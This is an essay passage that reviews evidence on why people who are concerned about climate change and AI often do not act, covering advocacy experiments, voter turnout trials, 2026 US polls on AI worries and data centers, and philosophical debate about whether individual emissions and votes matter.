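
The pattern extends beyond the United States. *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action* (Andre, Boneva et al., 2024) surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries and found that 69 percent were willing to give 1 percent of their income to fight global warming, 86 percent thought that people in their country should try to fight it, and 89 percent wanted more political action. According to Our World in Data's summary of the study, participants thought that only 43 percent of their compatriots would give the 1 percent, and people in every country underestimated the true figure.

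These estimates may be less wrong than they look. People can tell a survey they would give 1 percent of their income without having to give anything. Someone who guesses 43 percent may be thinking of how many people would actually give the money, and 43 percent could be closer to that number than 69 percent is. Sparkman and colleagues argue that flattering wording would have inflated the guesses along with the answers, but that argument holds only if participants were guessing how others would answer a poll, rather than how firmly they support the policy.

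Correcting the misperception seems to help a little. Andre (2024) reports an experiment in which about 8,000 American adults divided $450 between themselves and a charity that fights global warming, knowing that the researchers would carry out some of their choices. Participants who learned how many Americans try to fight global warming, or think that people should, gave more to the charity and supported climate policies more strongly. The information worked especially well on people skeptical about climate change. Kearney, Petersen and Frantz (2025) also found more support for climate policy among people who saw content about the positive thoughts and actions of others, and attributed the increase partly to a change in perceived norms.

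However, a similar correction was among the interventions that failed to increase tree planting in the 63-country experiment. None of these studies measured whether people became more likely to contact an official or go to a protest.

Misperceptions of support may also be smaller now, or for some policies. Behavioral Scientist's *We Still Underestimate Others' Support for Climate Action* reports an average gap of 20 percentage points in the United States across seven climate solutions, compared with 30 across the four policies in Sparkman's study.

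### Silence

People can't easily learn that their neighbors agree with them if nobody brings the subject up. The sociologist Kari Norgaard studied this kind of silence in a rural Norwegian community during the unusually warm winter of 2000 to 2001, when the snow came late and the local skiing suffered. The people she met knew about climate change and believed in it, but it rarely came up in conversation or local politics. Norgaard argued that thinking about it made them feel afraid, guilty and helpless, and that they avoided these feelings together, through shared habits about what to discuss. On her account, people who care about a subject may stay silent because it disturbs them.

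Fieldwork in one community can't show how common this is, but survey figures fit her account: half of the willing but inactive Americans don't discuss global warming with family and friends. Sparkman and colleagues suggest that people who wrongly think they are in the minority may be less willing to speak up, and their silence may then give others another reason to think the same.

Silence therefore separates the two willing groups more clearly than low collective efficacy does (28 points versus 13), but it has the weakest experimental support of the three explanations. There is some indirect evidence. Of the interventions Sinclair and colleagues tested, those that emphasized social relevance did most to motivate people to share news articles about climate change. Sharing an article is a small way to break the silence, but it is much easier than raising the subject at dinner.

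### Seventeen messages tested on 31,324 Americans

Researchers had mostly tested these explanations separately and with different kinds of action, so it was hard to tell which mattered most. In *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy*, Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) compared 17 interventions in a single experiment. They invited researchers and practitioners to submit interventions that people could complete online in under five minutes. From 60 submissions they identified 31 distinct ideas, which a panel of experts ranked without knowing who had proposed them. They tested 16 of these ideas, plus a letter to a future generation that had done well in the earlier 63-country experiment.

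| Message | What participants did |
|---|---|
| Collective efficacy and emotional benefits | Learned about successful climate campaigns and wrote about making friends through climate action |
| Binding moral foundations | Read that climate change is spoiling America's pure and sacred nature |
| Misperception correction: risks | Learned what climate change costs households |
| System justification | Read that protecting the environment is patriotic |
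| Letter to future generations | Wrote to a child about their efforts to protect the planet |
| Shifting focus from individual to collective action | Watched a scientist argue for organizing instead of worrying about carbon footprints |
| Linking individual and structural change | Read about how individuals can start wider social change |
| Threat, injustice and efficacy | Read frightening predictions together with possible solutions |
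| Hope and anger narratives | Read about people who harmed the environment and citizens who won improvements |
| Dynamic anger norm | Learned that more and more Americans are angry about inaction |
| Climate activist perspective taking | Watched activists, then wrote about their own experience of pollution or disaster |
| Bipartisan elite cues | Learned that politicians from both parties had backed climate measures |
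| Climate policy literacy | Watched an explanation of three climate policies |
| Connecting to ecological disruptions | Read about starving migratory birds |
| Global health threat | Learned how climate change harms people's health |
| Co-benefits | Read about benefits such as economic growth and cleaner air |
| Guilt-based collective responsibility | Read about America's large share of emissions |

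The researchers randomly assigned 31,324 US residents to one of these messages or to a control group, which watched a video about tying knots. Afterward, everyone could take several kinds of action. Public advocacy included signing up for a climate group's newsletter, sharing a video, and committing to talk about climate change or attend a march. Political advocacy included signing a petition, writing to a representative, and committing to support candidates who would act on climate change. Financial advocacy consisted of donating money and committing to leave a bank that funds fossil fuels. The researchers also asked participants to commit to flying less and eating less beef.

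The message about collective efficacy and emotional benefits did best overall. It raised public advocacy by 10 percentage points and political advocacy by 6. The appeal to sacred nature raised financial advocacy by 6 points, and correcting people's ideas about the costs of climate change raised commitments to lifestyle change by 6. For each outcome, the difference between the best message and the runner-up could be due to chance. Two popular approaches, guilt and co-benefits, had no detectable effect on any measured outcome.

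Among Democrats, the collective efficacy message again raised public advocacy (by 9 points) and political advocacy (by 4 points) the most. Most messages had little effect on Republicans, but the appeal to sacred nature raised their financial advocacy by 7 points.

The winning message addressed more than collective efficacy, so its success doesn't show that low collective efficacy is the main reason concerned people don't act. Goldwert and Vlasceanu describe its steps in the supplement to the study. Participants first answered whether sharing a video can help fight climate change, saw "You are right!" or "Wrong!", and read an explanation of why it does, which addresses response efficacy. They then read that 80 percent of Americans believe in taking climate-friendly action although many assume that only 60 percent do, which corrects a misperceived norm. Next, they read about the Sunrise Movement,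 a climate campaign that the message credited with helping to pass a major law, and about the benefits of marches, donations and letters to officials. Finally, they remembered or imagined forming a friendship through climate action.

Goldwert and colleagues ran follow-up studies to try to identify what produced the effect. The results suggested that stronger efficacy beliefs accounted for most of it, but that efficacy and positive emotion worked better together than either did alone. The researchers call these analyses exploratory.

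A more awkward problem is that the study measured whether people would share a video, write to an official, donate and commit to marching, all of which the message had recommended. Participants had just read that each of these actions works, so some probably gave the answer the researchers seemed to want. Goldwert and colleagues acknowledge that several of the best messages drew attention to collective action, and they suggest testing how much this matters.

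### Commitments and deeds

The 10-point increase doesn't mean that 10 more people in every 100 took action. Each participant's public advocacy score is an average of several items on the same scale, and the commitments to have a conversation and to march were ratings from 0 to 100. If a message raised both ratings by 20 points and didn't lead a single additional person to share a video or sign up for a newsletter, the score would still rise by 10 points. (This example is hypothetical.)

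Even in the control group, which watched a video about knots, 65 percent of people were willing to commit to attending climate marches and 68 percent to supporting climate-friendly candidates. Far fewer reported signing the petition (19 percent) or agreed to share the video (16 percent). In the terms of the Campbell paradigm, committing was therefore an easy act, and it is weak evidence that people will do hard ones.

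Two of the measures were of actual behavior. Participants could write a few words about climate change, which the researchers delivered to their representative, and 41 percent of the control group did so. Participants could also split $10 between themselves and an environmental organization.

Other messages increased letters and donations more than the collective efficacy message did. The patriotic message, system justification, increased letters the most. It multiplied the odds of writing one by 1.27, which would raise the share of people who wrote from 41 to about 47 percent. The main measure counted letters with any clear opinion, which would have included one calling climate change a hoax, but the effect was nearly the same (1.26) when only letters in favor of climate action were counted. The appeal to sacred nature increased donations the most, by about 70 cents out of the $10.

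Even these actions were easier than their real equivalents. Participants didn't have to find out who their representative was or how to reach them, which are two of the obstacles registered voters mention. Giving away the full $10 cost a participant only about 3 cents on average, because the researchers paid out the choices of just 100 of the more than 31,000 participants. The comparisons of actions were also exploratory, and with 17 messages, the top message on any single measure owes its rank partly to luck. Still, the message that gets people to say they will act may not be the one that gets them to act, so organizers should choose a message based on the action they want.

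People also did less the later an action appeared in the survey, whichever message they had seen. An organizer who wants letters should therefore probably ask for them first.

Goldwert and colleagues invited everyone back after two weeks to see whether the effects had lasted. About a quarter responded, and there were no detectable differences between the control group and any of the others. They correctly say that the follow-up was too small to detect modest effects. With roughly 450 people in each group, it would have detected an effect as large as the original 10 points nearly every time, but it would have missed an effect half that size about four times in ten. So the largest effect had probably faded at least partly within two weeks, unless the people who came back were unusual or the slightly different actions in the follow-up were harder to influence.

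### Getting environmentalists to vote

Voting is a better test of lasting political action because states keep public records of who voted, so researchers don't have to rely on what people say. These records are especially useful for studying environmentalists. WBUR's *Environmentalists Tend To Have Bad Voting Records* (2017) is an interview with Nathaniel Stinnett, the founder of the Environmental Voter Project, who had found that voters who rank the environment among their top two issues often don't vote, and that they lie about it. His organization uses survey data and voter files to identify registered voters who probably care a lot about the environment but seldom vote, then tries to get them to the polls.

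ideas42's *Getting Environmentalists to the Polls* (2019) describes three randomized trials that ideas42, a behavioral science organization, ran with the project in 2018:

- In Nevada's primary, with about 65,000 voters, text messages raised turnout by 1.22 percentage points over a control group that received nothing. That is one extra vote for every 82 people who received messages, at a cost of $5.33 per vote.
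- In Florida's primary, with more than a million voters, texts and letters raised turnout by 0.47 points. Letters cost much more than texts and didn't work detectably better.
- In Pennsylvania's general election, with about 550,000 voters, a letter that showed people their own public voting record produced turnout 0.61 points higher than a different letter did.

In the Pennsylvania trial, social pressure beat an appeal to personal efficacy. The researchers wrote the efficacy letter for people who think that their vote doesn't matter. It told them that statistical models had classified them as unlikely to vote and invited them to prove the models wrong, which a single person can do. The social pressure letter reminded people that others can see whether they vote. Because every group received a letter, the trial can't show whether the efficacy letter worked a little, did nothing or put people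 off.

A campaign that used more methods had a similar effect. Movement Labs (2025) tested a campaign by the Environmental Voter Project in New York City's mayoral primary in June 2025. The study compared 121,256 voters whom the campaign targeted with online ads, phone calls, postcards and letters to 21,208 whom it did not target. The campaign raised turnout by 1.0 percentage point, or about 1,200 votes.

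These effects are much smaller than those in the megastudy, but they are changes in actual behavior among people who usually don't vote. The trials were also very large, so chance is unlikely to explain the results. But organizations involved in the campaigns wrote both reports and had an interest in good results. Mitchell, a political scientist at Berkeley, adds that turnout campaigns tend to work best on people who were already likely to vote. The New York campaign included voters with up to a 60 percent predicted chance of voting, so some of the extra votes may have come from people who needed little persuading.

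The messages hardly mention the environment. One of the New York ads told people that record numbers were voting and that they should "be a good voter." According to ThinkProgress' *A 'Jaw-Dropping' 15 Million Super-Environmentalists Don't Vote In The Midterms*, the project avoids the subject because its own trials show that talking about the environment isn't an effective way to get these people to vote. The project uses their concern only to decide whom to contact, and in this respect its method resembles a green default.

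The method helps the climate only if the statistical models have identified the right people and those people vote as their concern suggests. Ballots are secret, so the trials can't check how they vote. The project hopes that when more environmentalists vote, politicians will take more notice of them.

It is also unclear how long the effects last, because each trial measured turnout in only one election. Environmental Voter Project's *Why We Do It* calls voting a "sticky" habit and says people who vote once are much more likely to vote again. ideas42 also thinks the evidence for this is strong. But the project contacts the same people before every local, state and federal election, so if they keep voting, the reason could be either habit or the continued contact. The project could find out by ending contact with a random half of its new voters and tracking turnout in both halves, much as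 Allcott and Rogers followed households after their energy comparisons stopped.

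## Concern about AI: what people say, how they rank it and what they do

Anyone who wanted to apply the Environmental Voter Project's method to AI would first have to find out what worries people about it. One person who tells a pollster that they are worried about AI may fear that it will escape human control, while another may expect to lose their job to it. A third may live beside the site of a new data center, a building full of the computers that train and run AI models, and worry about their electricity bill.

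Pollsters often count all of these people together, but their concerns could differ a lot in how readily they come to mind and in what people do about them, so "dormant" might describe only one of these concerns. Most of the evidence is American, and much of it comes from the weeks around the midterm elections of November 3, 2026.

### What people say when asked

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, published a poll of American adults in October 2026. In the poll, 64 percent called AI's development "too fast," 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers.

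The answer about human control comes closest to measuring fear of catastrophe, but it doesn't quite do so. People can think human control is extremely important without being afraid that a catastrophe will happen.

Questions about a pause have a similar weakness. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause in developing it until someone proves it safe. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. These shares total well over 100 percent, so at least a third of adults supported both. A person could consistently want a pause first and slow development afterward, but some people were probably agreeing with whatever sounded careful.

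The October and February polls can't show whether concern rose, fell or stayed the same, because their sets of answers were too different. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63 percent said "too quickly" in February, almost the same as the 64 percent in October. But 16 percent of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, while the three answers in the October poll add up to 99 percent and leave almost no room for unsure people. Among Pew's respondents who had an opinion, 75 percent said "too quickly." The similar figures therefore don't establish that the public hardly reacted when even leaders of AI companies began to call for a slowdown between the two polls.

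Chapman University's annual survey of American fears has a related problem. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that fear of AI harming the political process ranked third and fear of AI hurting the economy ranked seventh, both above climate change. This was the first time fears about AI had made the top ten, but they may have been just as common the year before. According to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek news report on the survey, the researchers had not previously asked specifically about AI.

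The survey covered 1,221 adults, who answered online between April 7 and 21, 2026. Of these, 51.9 percent were afraid or very afraid of AI harming the political process, which ranked third, and 49.7 percent of AI hurting the economy, which ranked seventh. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about 3 percentage points, so the two are practically tied.

The fear ranked just below AI's effect on politics was that a loved one will become seriously ill, at 51.8 percent. People probably do not think about these two fears equally often, but a list of fears shows only how many people say they have each one.

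### The economy in general and one's own job

Jobs and prices are easier to imagine than a loss of human control, and pollsters have asked about them more precisely. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,062 adults between September 28 and October 4, 2026, for *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026). Half were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy, compared with 73 percent for the price of food and consumer goods and 21 percent for the stock market.

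More people expect AI to cut jobs than worry about losing their own. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 7 in 10 Americans thought in March 2026 that AI would cut jobs. But Saad (2026), in Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, found that only 27 percent of workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete. Gallup's question covers all technology, so the share who worry about AI in particular could be even lower.

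The 27 percent is up 7 points in a year, and it may matter more for action than the larger number. In the comprehensive exam study, students acted on their attitudes mostly when they would have to take the exam themselves. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota who pictures driverless trucks running on the interstate day and night. He has more reason to write to his senator than someone who only expects unemployment to rise.

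Theusch also shows why the broad questions are hard to interpret. Someone with his worry could say that AI is developing too fast, and so could someone who fears that it will wipe out humanity. A pollster who asks only about speed will count them as having the same concern.

### How high AI ranks

Gallup measures salience with an open-ended question: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" It asked 1,200 adults by telephone between July 1 and 19, 2026. Fewer than 0.5 percent of the answers (fewer than six people) fell under "advancement of computers/technology," and 1 percent fell under the environment, pollution and climate change (Gallup, 2026).

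Technology rose to 1 percent in August and stayed there in September, level with the environment. The change is far too small to show that AI became more salient over the summer. Technology had also been at 1 percent in April, and because the figures are rounded, a handful of people can make the difference between "under 0.5" and "1."

The category also fits AI poorly. Someone who says "jobs" because she expects a chatbot to replace her probably ends up under unemployment, and someone who blames a data center for his electricity bill may end up under the cost of living. The share of people who had AI in mind is therefore probably higher than the technology line suggests, but the published table doesn't show by how much.

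People answer very differently when pollsters read out the issues. Before the midterms, Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters how important each of 16 issues was to their vote. AI was very important to 44 percent, the environment and climate policy to 41 percent, and the economy to 84 percent. The table compares some of these answers with those to Gallup's open question in September. The categories match only roughly, and Gallup interviewed all adults rather than registered voters.

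| Issue | Pew Research Center: very important to their vote (%) | Gallup: named as the top problem (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Economy (for Gallup, all economic problems) | 84 | 31 |
| Future of democracy, elections | 73 | 3 |
| Healthcare | 68 | 3 |
| Education | 62 | 1 |
| Immigration | 59 | 10 |
| Crime | 52 | 1 |
| Abortion | 46 | 1 |
| Guns | 45 | Under 0.5 |
| AI (for Gallup, technology) | 44 | 1 |
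| Environment and climate | 41 | 1 |

AI falls from 44 percent to 1, and nearly every other issue falls in the same way. Education drops from 62 percent to 1, and guns from 45 to almost nothing. Hardly anyone would call American concern about guns or abortion dormant, since both have had large, well-organized movements on each side for decades. A score near zero on the open question therefore shows only that very few people think the issue is the country's biggest problem, not that concern about it is dormant.

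### Why the two kinds of question differ so much

Most of the difference comes from how many answers people can give. In Pew's survey, a voter can call every issue very important. The percentages for all 16 issues add up to 823, so the average voter called about eight of them very important. Gallup's percentages add up to 133, so people gave about 1.3 answers each. Of the people Gallup surveyed, 30 percent named the government and poor leadership, which left fewer answers for everything else.

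Rowland's *Poll: Inflation Tops US Voter Concerns, National Debt Near The Bottom* describes a third poll, from October 2026, in which 2,527 registered voters picked their top three issues from a list of 21. Healthcare was among the top three for 28 percent. By comparison, 68 percent of voters call it very important when they can choose as many issues as they like, and 3 percent of adults name it when they have to come up with an answer themselves. Rowland's poll used volunteers from an online panel and text messages, so the three figures aren't exactly comparable. Still, most of the drop, from 68 to 28 percent, happens while people have a list in front of them, which suggests that the limit on answers matters more than forgetting.

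Forgetting probably matters too. A list reminds people of AI when they might not otherwise have thought of it that week. Karlyn Bowman, who has studied public opinion since the 1970s, told Rowland that people feel price increases directly, whereas issues such as government debt are abstract and "people don't think about them in their daily lives." Drivers see the price of gasoline every time they fill their tanks, but people who use AI just as often see nothing on the screen that shows how likely it is to escape human control.

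The questions also measure different things. Someone who thinks poor leadership is the country's biggest problem might still choose between two candidates based on their views on AI.

Even closed questions produce different results. In *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, Saad (2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the war in Iran led voters' priorities in Gallup's pre-election poll. Climate change came last of the 11 issues, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*, with 29 percent of 1,057 registered voters calling it extremely important. That is 12 points below Pew's figure for the environment and climate policy. Gallup's respondents could also answer "very important," so those with milder concern could choose that instead. Comparing Pew's 44 percent for AI with Gallup's 29 percent for climate would wrongly suggest that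 AI is far ahead.

The best single test of salience is to compare concern about AI with other demands on the government. National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war* describes an AP-NORC poll taken before the midterms. Around 4 in 10 registered voters wanted new laws on AI to be a high priority for the next Congress, compared with about 8 in 10 for lowering the cost of living, roughly 7 in 10 for ending the war with Iran and about half for cutting the budget deficit.

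Roughly 8 in 10 adults think it very important that the government keep AI under human control, while about 4 in 10 voters want Congress to make AI laws one of its top priorities. Some of the other voters may think existing laws are enough, or doubt that Congress would write good ones. But many of them probably care about the issue and care more about several other issues.

Voters therefore consider AI much less important than the economy and about as important as climate, guns and abortion. It ranks eleventh of the 16 issues on Pew's list. The parties' voters also differ less on the importance of AI than on that of climate policy, with 54 percent of Democratic voters and 34 percent of Republican voters calling AI very important.

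### Voting and data centers

Polls on voting seem to show that people are ready to act. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* reports that in a Quinnipiac poll before the midterms, nearly three-quarters of voters said they were more likely to vote for a candidate who supports stricter guardrails on AI development.

This overstates how many votes AI can move. A lifelong Republican can honestly say she prefers candidates who want guardrails, yet never consider voting for a Democrat who wants them. The question also leaves out every other issue on the ballot. In the Campbell paradigm, giving that answer would rank among the easiest behaviors.

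Data centers are the clearest case in which people have gone further. In the same poll, nearly three-quarters of voters opposed allowing an AI data center in their community, including 55 percent of Republicans. Pew found that 61 percent of registered voters dislike leaders who support building data centers near them, while 8 percent like such leaders. The strength of feeling is more unusual, with 43 percent disliking them "a lot." *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that big majorities of voters in CBS News exit polls opposed data centers in their own communities.

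Besides these opinions, there are signs of action. Marketplace reports that community opposition hardened after the spring among supporters of both parties, and Ortutay and Sanders write that data centers were a prominent issue in major races. According to WSHU, leaders in Connecticut and New York have either approved moratoriums on AI data centers or spoken out against the centers. Officials don't usually turn away large investments without a reason, so residents have probably put pressure on them, though a moratorium doesn't show how many residents did so.

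The theory of planned behavior helps explain why this concern became active. Someone who opposes a data center can do something specific, such as speak at a zoning hearing on a certain evening. Her neighbors face the same noise and electricity prices, so they may well expect her to come. She knows where to go, and the town can reject the project. Her attitude, the subjective norm and her perceived behavioral control therefore all favor going. Someone who fears that a company will lose control of its most advanced model has no such hearing to attend.

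However, people who oppose a data center are not necessarily acting on a fear of AI. Tim Malloy, a polling analyst at Quinnipiac, attributes the opposition to immediate concerns about the environment, noise and energy use. Many of the same residents might fight a warehouse or a power plant just as hard, and some may use chatbots themselves.

### People who worry about AI and use it anyway

Private use of AI has risen, although concern about AI would suggest a fall. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of Americans who never use AI for personal activities in everyday life fell from 51 percent in April 2025 to 38 percent that November, when NORC surveyed 1,090 adults. The share who use it daily rose from 14 to 21 percent over the same months. At work, the share who used AI every day rose from 15 to 23 percent.

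Meanwhile, people's views of AI got worse. The Quinnipiac University Poll described this combination in March 2026. In February, Pew Research Center (2026) found that more adults expected AI to have a bad effect on them than a good one. This looks like the attitude-behavior gap that environmental researchers find among people who fly.

Part of the apparent gap between worry about AI and use of it may come from who started using it. If the new users were mostly people who already liked AI, use and worry could both rise without any one person becoming inconsistent. The Chapman survey gives this some support, because 46 percent of people who used AI at least once a week feared its effect on politics, compared with 55 percent of those who never used it. Still, that is nearly half of weekly users, so many people both use AI and fear it.

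The compatibility principle suggests that people who worry about AI and use it anyway need not be inconsistent. Someone can fear AI's effect on elections and still like using it for spreadsheets, because these are attitudes toward different things. That person may also doubt that giving up a chatbot would make elections safer.

### The missing measure of political action

The figures above don't measure whether people have written to a senator, signed a petition, joined a boycott or marched over AI. On climate change, the George Mason center asked the same people what they would do and what they had done. Researchers need to ask both questions about AI to distinguish people who are unwilling to act from those who are willing but haven't acted.

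A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026) measured a milder kind of involvement, the willingness of a nationally representative sample of American adults to engage with science related to AI. Respondents saw both risks and benefits in the technology. Wanting to learn about AI research or discuss it could lead someone to political action, but many people are interested in a scientific subject without wanting to regulate it.

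Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies conducted between 2014 and 2023. They found that the vast majority of questions in public opinion surveys about AI concerned what people know or believe, rather than how they feel or behave. They point to research on actual and perceived support for climate action as a model for similar work on AI.

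Such a survey would have to be large. Suppose, for illustration, that 3 percent of adults had contacted an official about AI in the past year. An ordinary poll of 1,200 people would include about 36 of them. If 25 had contacted the official about a data center and the rest about jobs, surveillance or the end of the world, each group would be too small to support conclusions about the country. The survey would also have to ask what each person's concern was. Otherwise, complaints about data centers would make it look as if people were acting on every concern about AI.

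### Outside the United States

These results may not hold in some other countries, where people may not be very worried about AI. Dreksler and colleagues found that the British public, like the American public, may be more concerned than optimistic about AI's effects, although surveys disagree and many people have mixed feelings. People in China and India are often more positive. Those who expect AI to improve their lives and do nothing to restrain it have no gap between their attitude and their behavior.

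The review dates from January 2025, isn't systematic, and mostly covers North America and Europe. It warns against applying the results to other regions and says that surveys starkly underrepresent the Global South.

In most places, AI would face strong competition for people's attention anyway. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) describes a Gallup survey of about 1,000 people aged 15 and over in each of 107 countries, conducted between March and October 2025. Politics ranked first in the United States and only eight other countries. If people elsewhere mostly think of prices and wages when an interviewer asks about their country's problems, a low score for AI is as uninformative about them as it is about Americans.

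### Which concern is dormant

Concern about local data centers is not dormant. Most voters express it, and many feel it strongly. It has also become an issue in election campaigns and affected decisions in at least two states, though the number of residents who have acted on it is uncertain.

Concern about jobs is harder to classify. It is common, and worry about one's own job is growing. It is probably more salient than the technology line in Gallup's table suggests, because some of it is likely counted under unemployment and the economy. Workers who retrain because of AI have also acted on their concern, though not politically. Without figures on what worried workers do, it would be premature to call this concern dormant.

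Fear of catastrophe is the best candidate for dormant concern about AI. People readily agree that AI must stay under human control, but far fewer want AI laws near the top of the agenda, and the most visible action against AI is mostly about other issues. The last part of the definition, that people do little about their concern, is plausible here but still an assumption.

There may also be less dormant concern than the polls suggest. If many people agree that AI must stay under human control only because it would be odd to disagree, their concern is shallow rather than dormant. Pollsters could check by asking the same people twice, several months apart. Suppose 60 percent say they fear a catastrophe each time (again an invented figure). If nearly all of them are the same people, their concern is stable, and stable concern predicts behavior best. If each person's two answers are unrelated,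 only 36 percent will say so both times, and the unchanged total will hide that many people changed their minds.

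## What one person can do about emissions and about AI

Individual action seems somewhat less available for AI than for emissions, because a household can burn less heating oil but does not train AI systems. People can still act politically on both issues, and philosophers disagree about whether burning less oil at home makes any difference.

One person's contribution can be divisible or pivotal. A divisible contribution does a little good with each unit, whatever other people do. The standard example is keeping a ton of carbon dioxide out of the air. A pivotal contribution matters only if it helps tip a decision, as a vote does in a very close election.

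### A ton at a time

The value of a divisible contribution is the number of units times the value of each. For emissions, economists estimate the value of each unit as the social cost of carbon, which is the harm, in money, that one more metric ton of carbon dioxide does over the years. Resources for the Future's *When Put to the Test, Higher Social Cost of Carbon Stands Firm* gives a well-known estimate of $185, in 2020 dollars, for a ton emitted in 2020. If a woman avoids two tons a year by driving less (an invented figure), she prevents 2 × $185, or $370, of harm a year.

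The estimate is very uncertain. In *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon*, Moore, Drupp and colleagues (2024) combined 1,823 estimates from 147 studies and adjusted them toward the assumptions that experts prefer. The average was $283 per ton, with a 5 to 95 percent range of $32 to $874, so the woman's two tons could be worth from $64 to $1,748. American officials used values between $42 and $190 per ton until the Trump administration told agencies to leave such costs out unless the law requires them, according to The Daily Climate's *Trump White House tells agencies to ignore climate costs when writing rules*.

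The philosopher John Broome (2023), in *Utilitarianism and Climate Change*, thinks that $185 is probably too low. Estimates like it leave out the chance of a catastrophe, and they generally count a death in a poor country for less than a death in a rich one. He also made a rough estimate in hours of life. By his reckoning, one ton shortens people's lives by about 4 hours in total, so the woman saves 8 hours a year. A typical European emits 560 tons in a lifetime, which comes to about three months of other people's lives. (The hours and the dollars overlap, because deaths account for about half of the $185.)

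### Tipping a decision

The value of a contribution that could tip a decision is the probability that it does times the value of the better outcome. Neither number is easy to estimate, so the following example uses invented ones.

Suppose a million other people vote in a Senate election, and the candidate who wants stricter AI laws is equally likely to get any number of their votes from 480,000 to 520,000. The chance of an exact tie is then about 1 in 40,000. A coin toss would settle a tie, so one more vote for her raises her chance of winning by half of that, or 1 in 80,000. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 100 chance that her seat decides whether an AI law passes. One more voter then has a 1 in 8 million chance of getting the law passed.

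AI has no standard estimate like the social cost of carbon, so the value of the law is a guess too. If the law lowers the probability of a disaster that kills a million people by 1 percentage point, it saves 10,000 lives on average. Broome counts a life saved from malaria as 30 more years, or 262,800 hours. At that rate, the vote is worth 10,000 × 262,800 ÷ 8,000,000, or about 330 hours of life.

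The table compares this vote with the two tons, and with a vote that has the same chance of passing a climate law.

| Act | What it would achieve | Expected hours of life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Driving less for a year | 2 tons avoided | 8 |
| Voting for a climate law | 1 in 8 million chance of avoiding 100 million tons | 50 |
| Voting for an AI law, optimistic guess | 1 in 8 million chance of cutting the risk by 1 percentage point | 330 |
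| Voting for an AI law, pessimistic guess | 1 in 8 million chance of cutting the risk by 0.01 percentage points | 3 |

The two guesses about the AI law differ by a factor of 100, and it would be hard to show that either is wrong. The law might also do harm, for example by favoring a careless company over a careful one, and then the vote would have a negative value. The vote's value also depends on how close the election is. If polls showed that the candidate would get between 540,000 and 580,000 votes, one more vote would be worth nearly nothing, however good the law.

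So not all climate action divides into individual shares. Someone worried about the climate can drive less and vote, and in this example the vote does more. Someone worried about AI can vote too, but has no equivalent of the two tons, at least none with a published value.

### Does one person's ton do any harm?

The $370 figure depends on each ton counting, which some philosophers deny. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, surveyed the moral principles that might oblige individuals to cut their emissions and concluded that none of them does. His example was driving a gas-guzzling SUV on a sunny Sunday, just for fun. He argued that the drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for global warming, which would be just as bad if he stayed at home. He granted that it is morally better not to waste gas, but he didn't think anyone has a duty not to. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong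 (2018), in *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, defended the same view against a longer list of objections.

If they are right, a person who worries about the climate is in much the same position as one who worries about AI. The only useful thing either can do alone is try to sway a collective decision.

*Emergence and Incremental Impact* (2020) replies that large amounts of greenhouse gas do harm and consist of small amounts. If a harmful amount had to reach some minimum before it did any harm, then whatever brought the total up to that minimum made the difference. If there is no such minimum, the harm presumably grows gradually, and each addition makes it slightly worse.

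Even if emissions cause harm only at certain thresholds, the average harm per ton can stay the same. Suppose, in another invented example, that every millionth ton triggers a flood that does $185 million of damage, and the other tons do none. A driver who doesn't know how close the next flood is has a 1 in a million chance of triggering it by emitting one ton. The expected harm from that ton is $185, the same as if every ton did $185 of damage.

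In that case emissions are pivotal too, and the remaining difference from voting is mostly one of knowledge. A voter can learn from the polls that her vote won't matter this year, but a driver can't find out how much more emissions it would take to trigger the next flood. Mark Budolfson, who argues against both Broome and Sinnott-Armstrong, defends the idea that people aren't required to do something they know to be both burdensome and futile. That idea can excuse a voter in a one-sided election more easily than it can excuse the driver.

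Broome's own argument, in his 2019 article "Against Denialism", starts from how emissions change the weather. *Against Broome's "Against Denialism"* (Bakshi 2023) sets it out in detail. Small changes in the atmosphere grow until, a few decades later, the weather all over the world is different from what it would have been. Because of one Sunday drive, typhoons will form at different times and places, and different people will die. Nobody can know whether the drive will do good or harm on balance, and Broome thinks the two are about equally likely. But he argues that when people can't know the result of an act, they should judge it by its average result. On average, more carbon dioxide does harm, and the social cost of carbon measures that average harm.

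Bakshi objects that the argument would also apply to breathing. People breathe out about a kilogram of carbon dioxide a day, so if any expected harm makes an act wrong, they ought to skip a breath whenever they can do so without discomfort. The usual answer is that plants recently took this carbon out of the air, so breathing adds almost nothing to the total. Bakshi says Broome can't give this answer because Broome cares only about expected harm. That seems mistaken, since the carbon's source affects the expected harm. Even if the carbon did count, a kilogram a day at $185 per ton would do 18.5 cents of harm a day, which the benefit of breathing would justify.

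Bakshi's other main objection is that staying at home also changes the weather, so by Broome's reasoning it must be harmful too. But the unpredictable effects of driving and of staying at home are each as likely to be good as bad, so the difference that matters is that driving warms the planet slightly more. The objection does show that the typhoons matter less to the argument than Broome suggests. They show that a drive has large effects, but only the average harm per ton gives a reason to avoid it.

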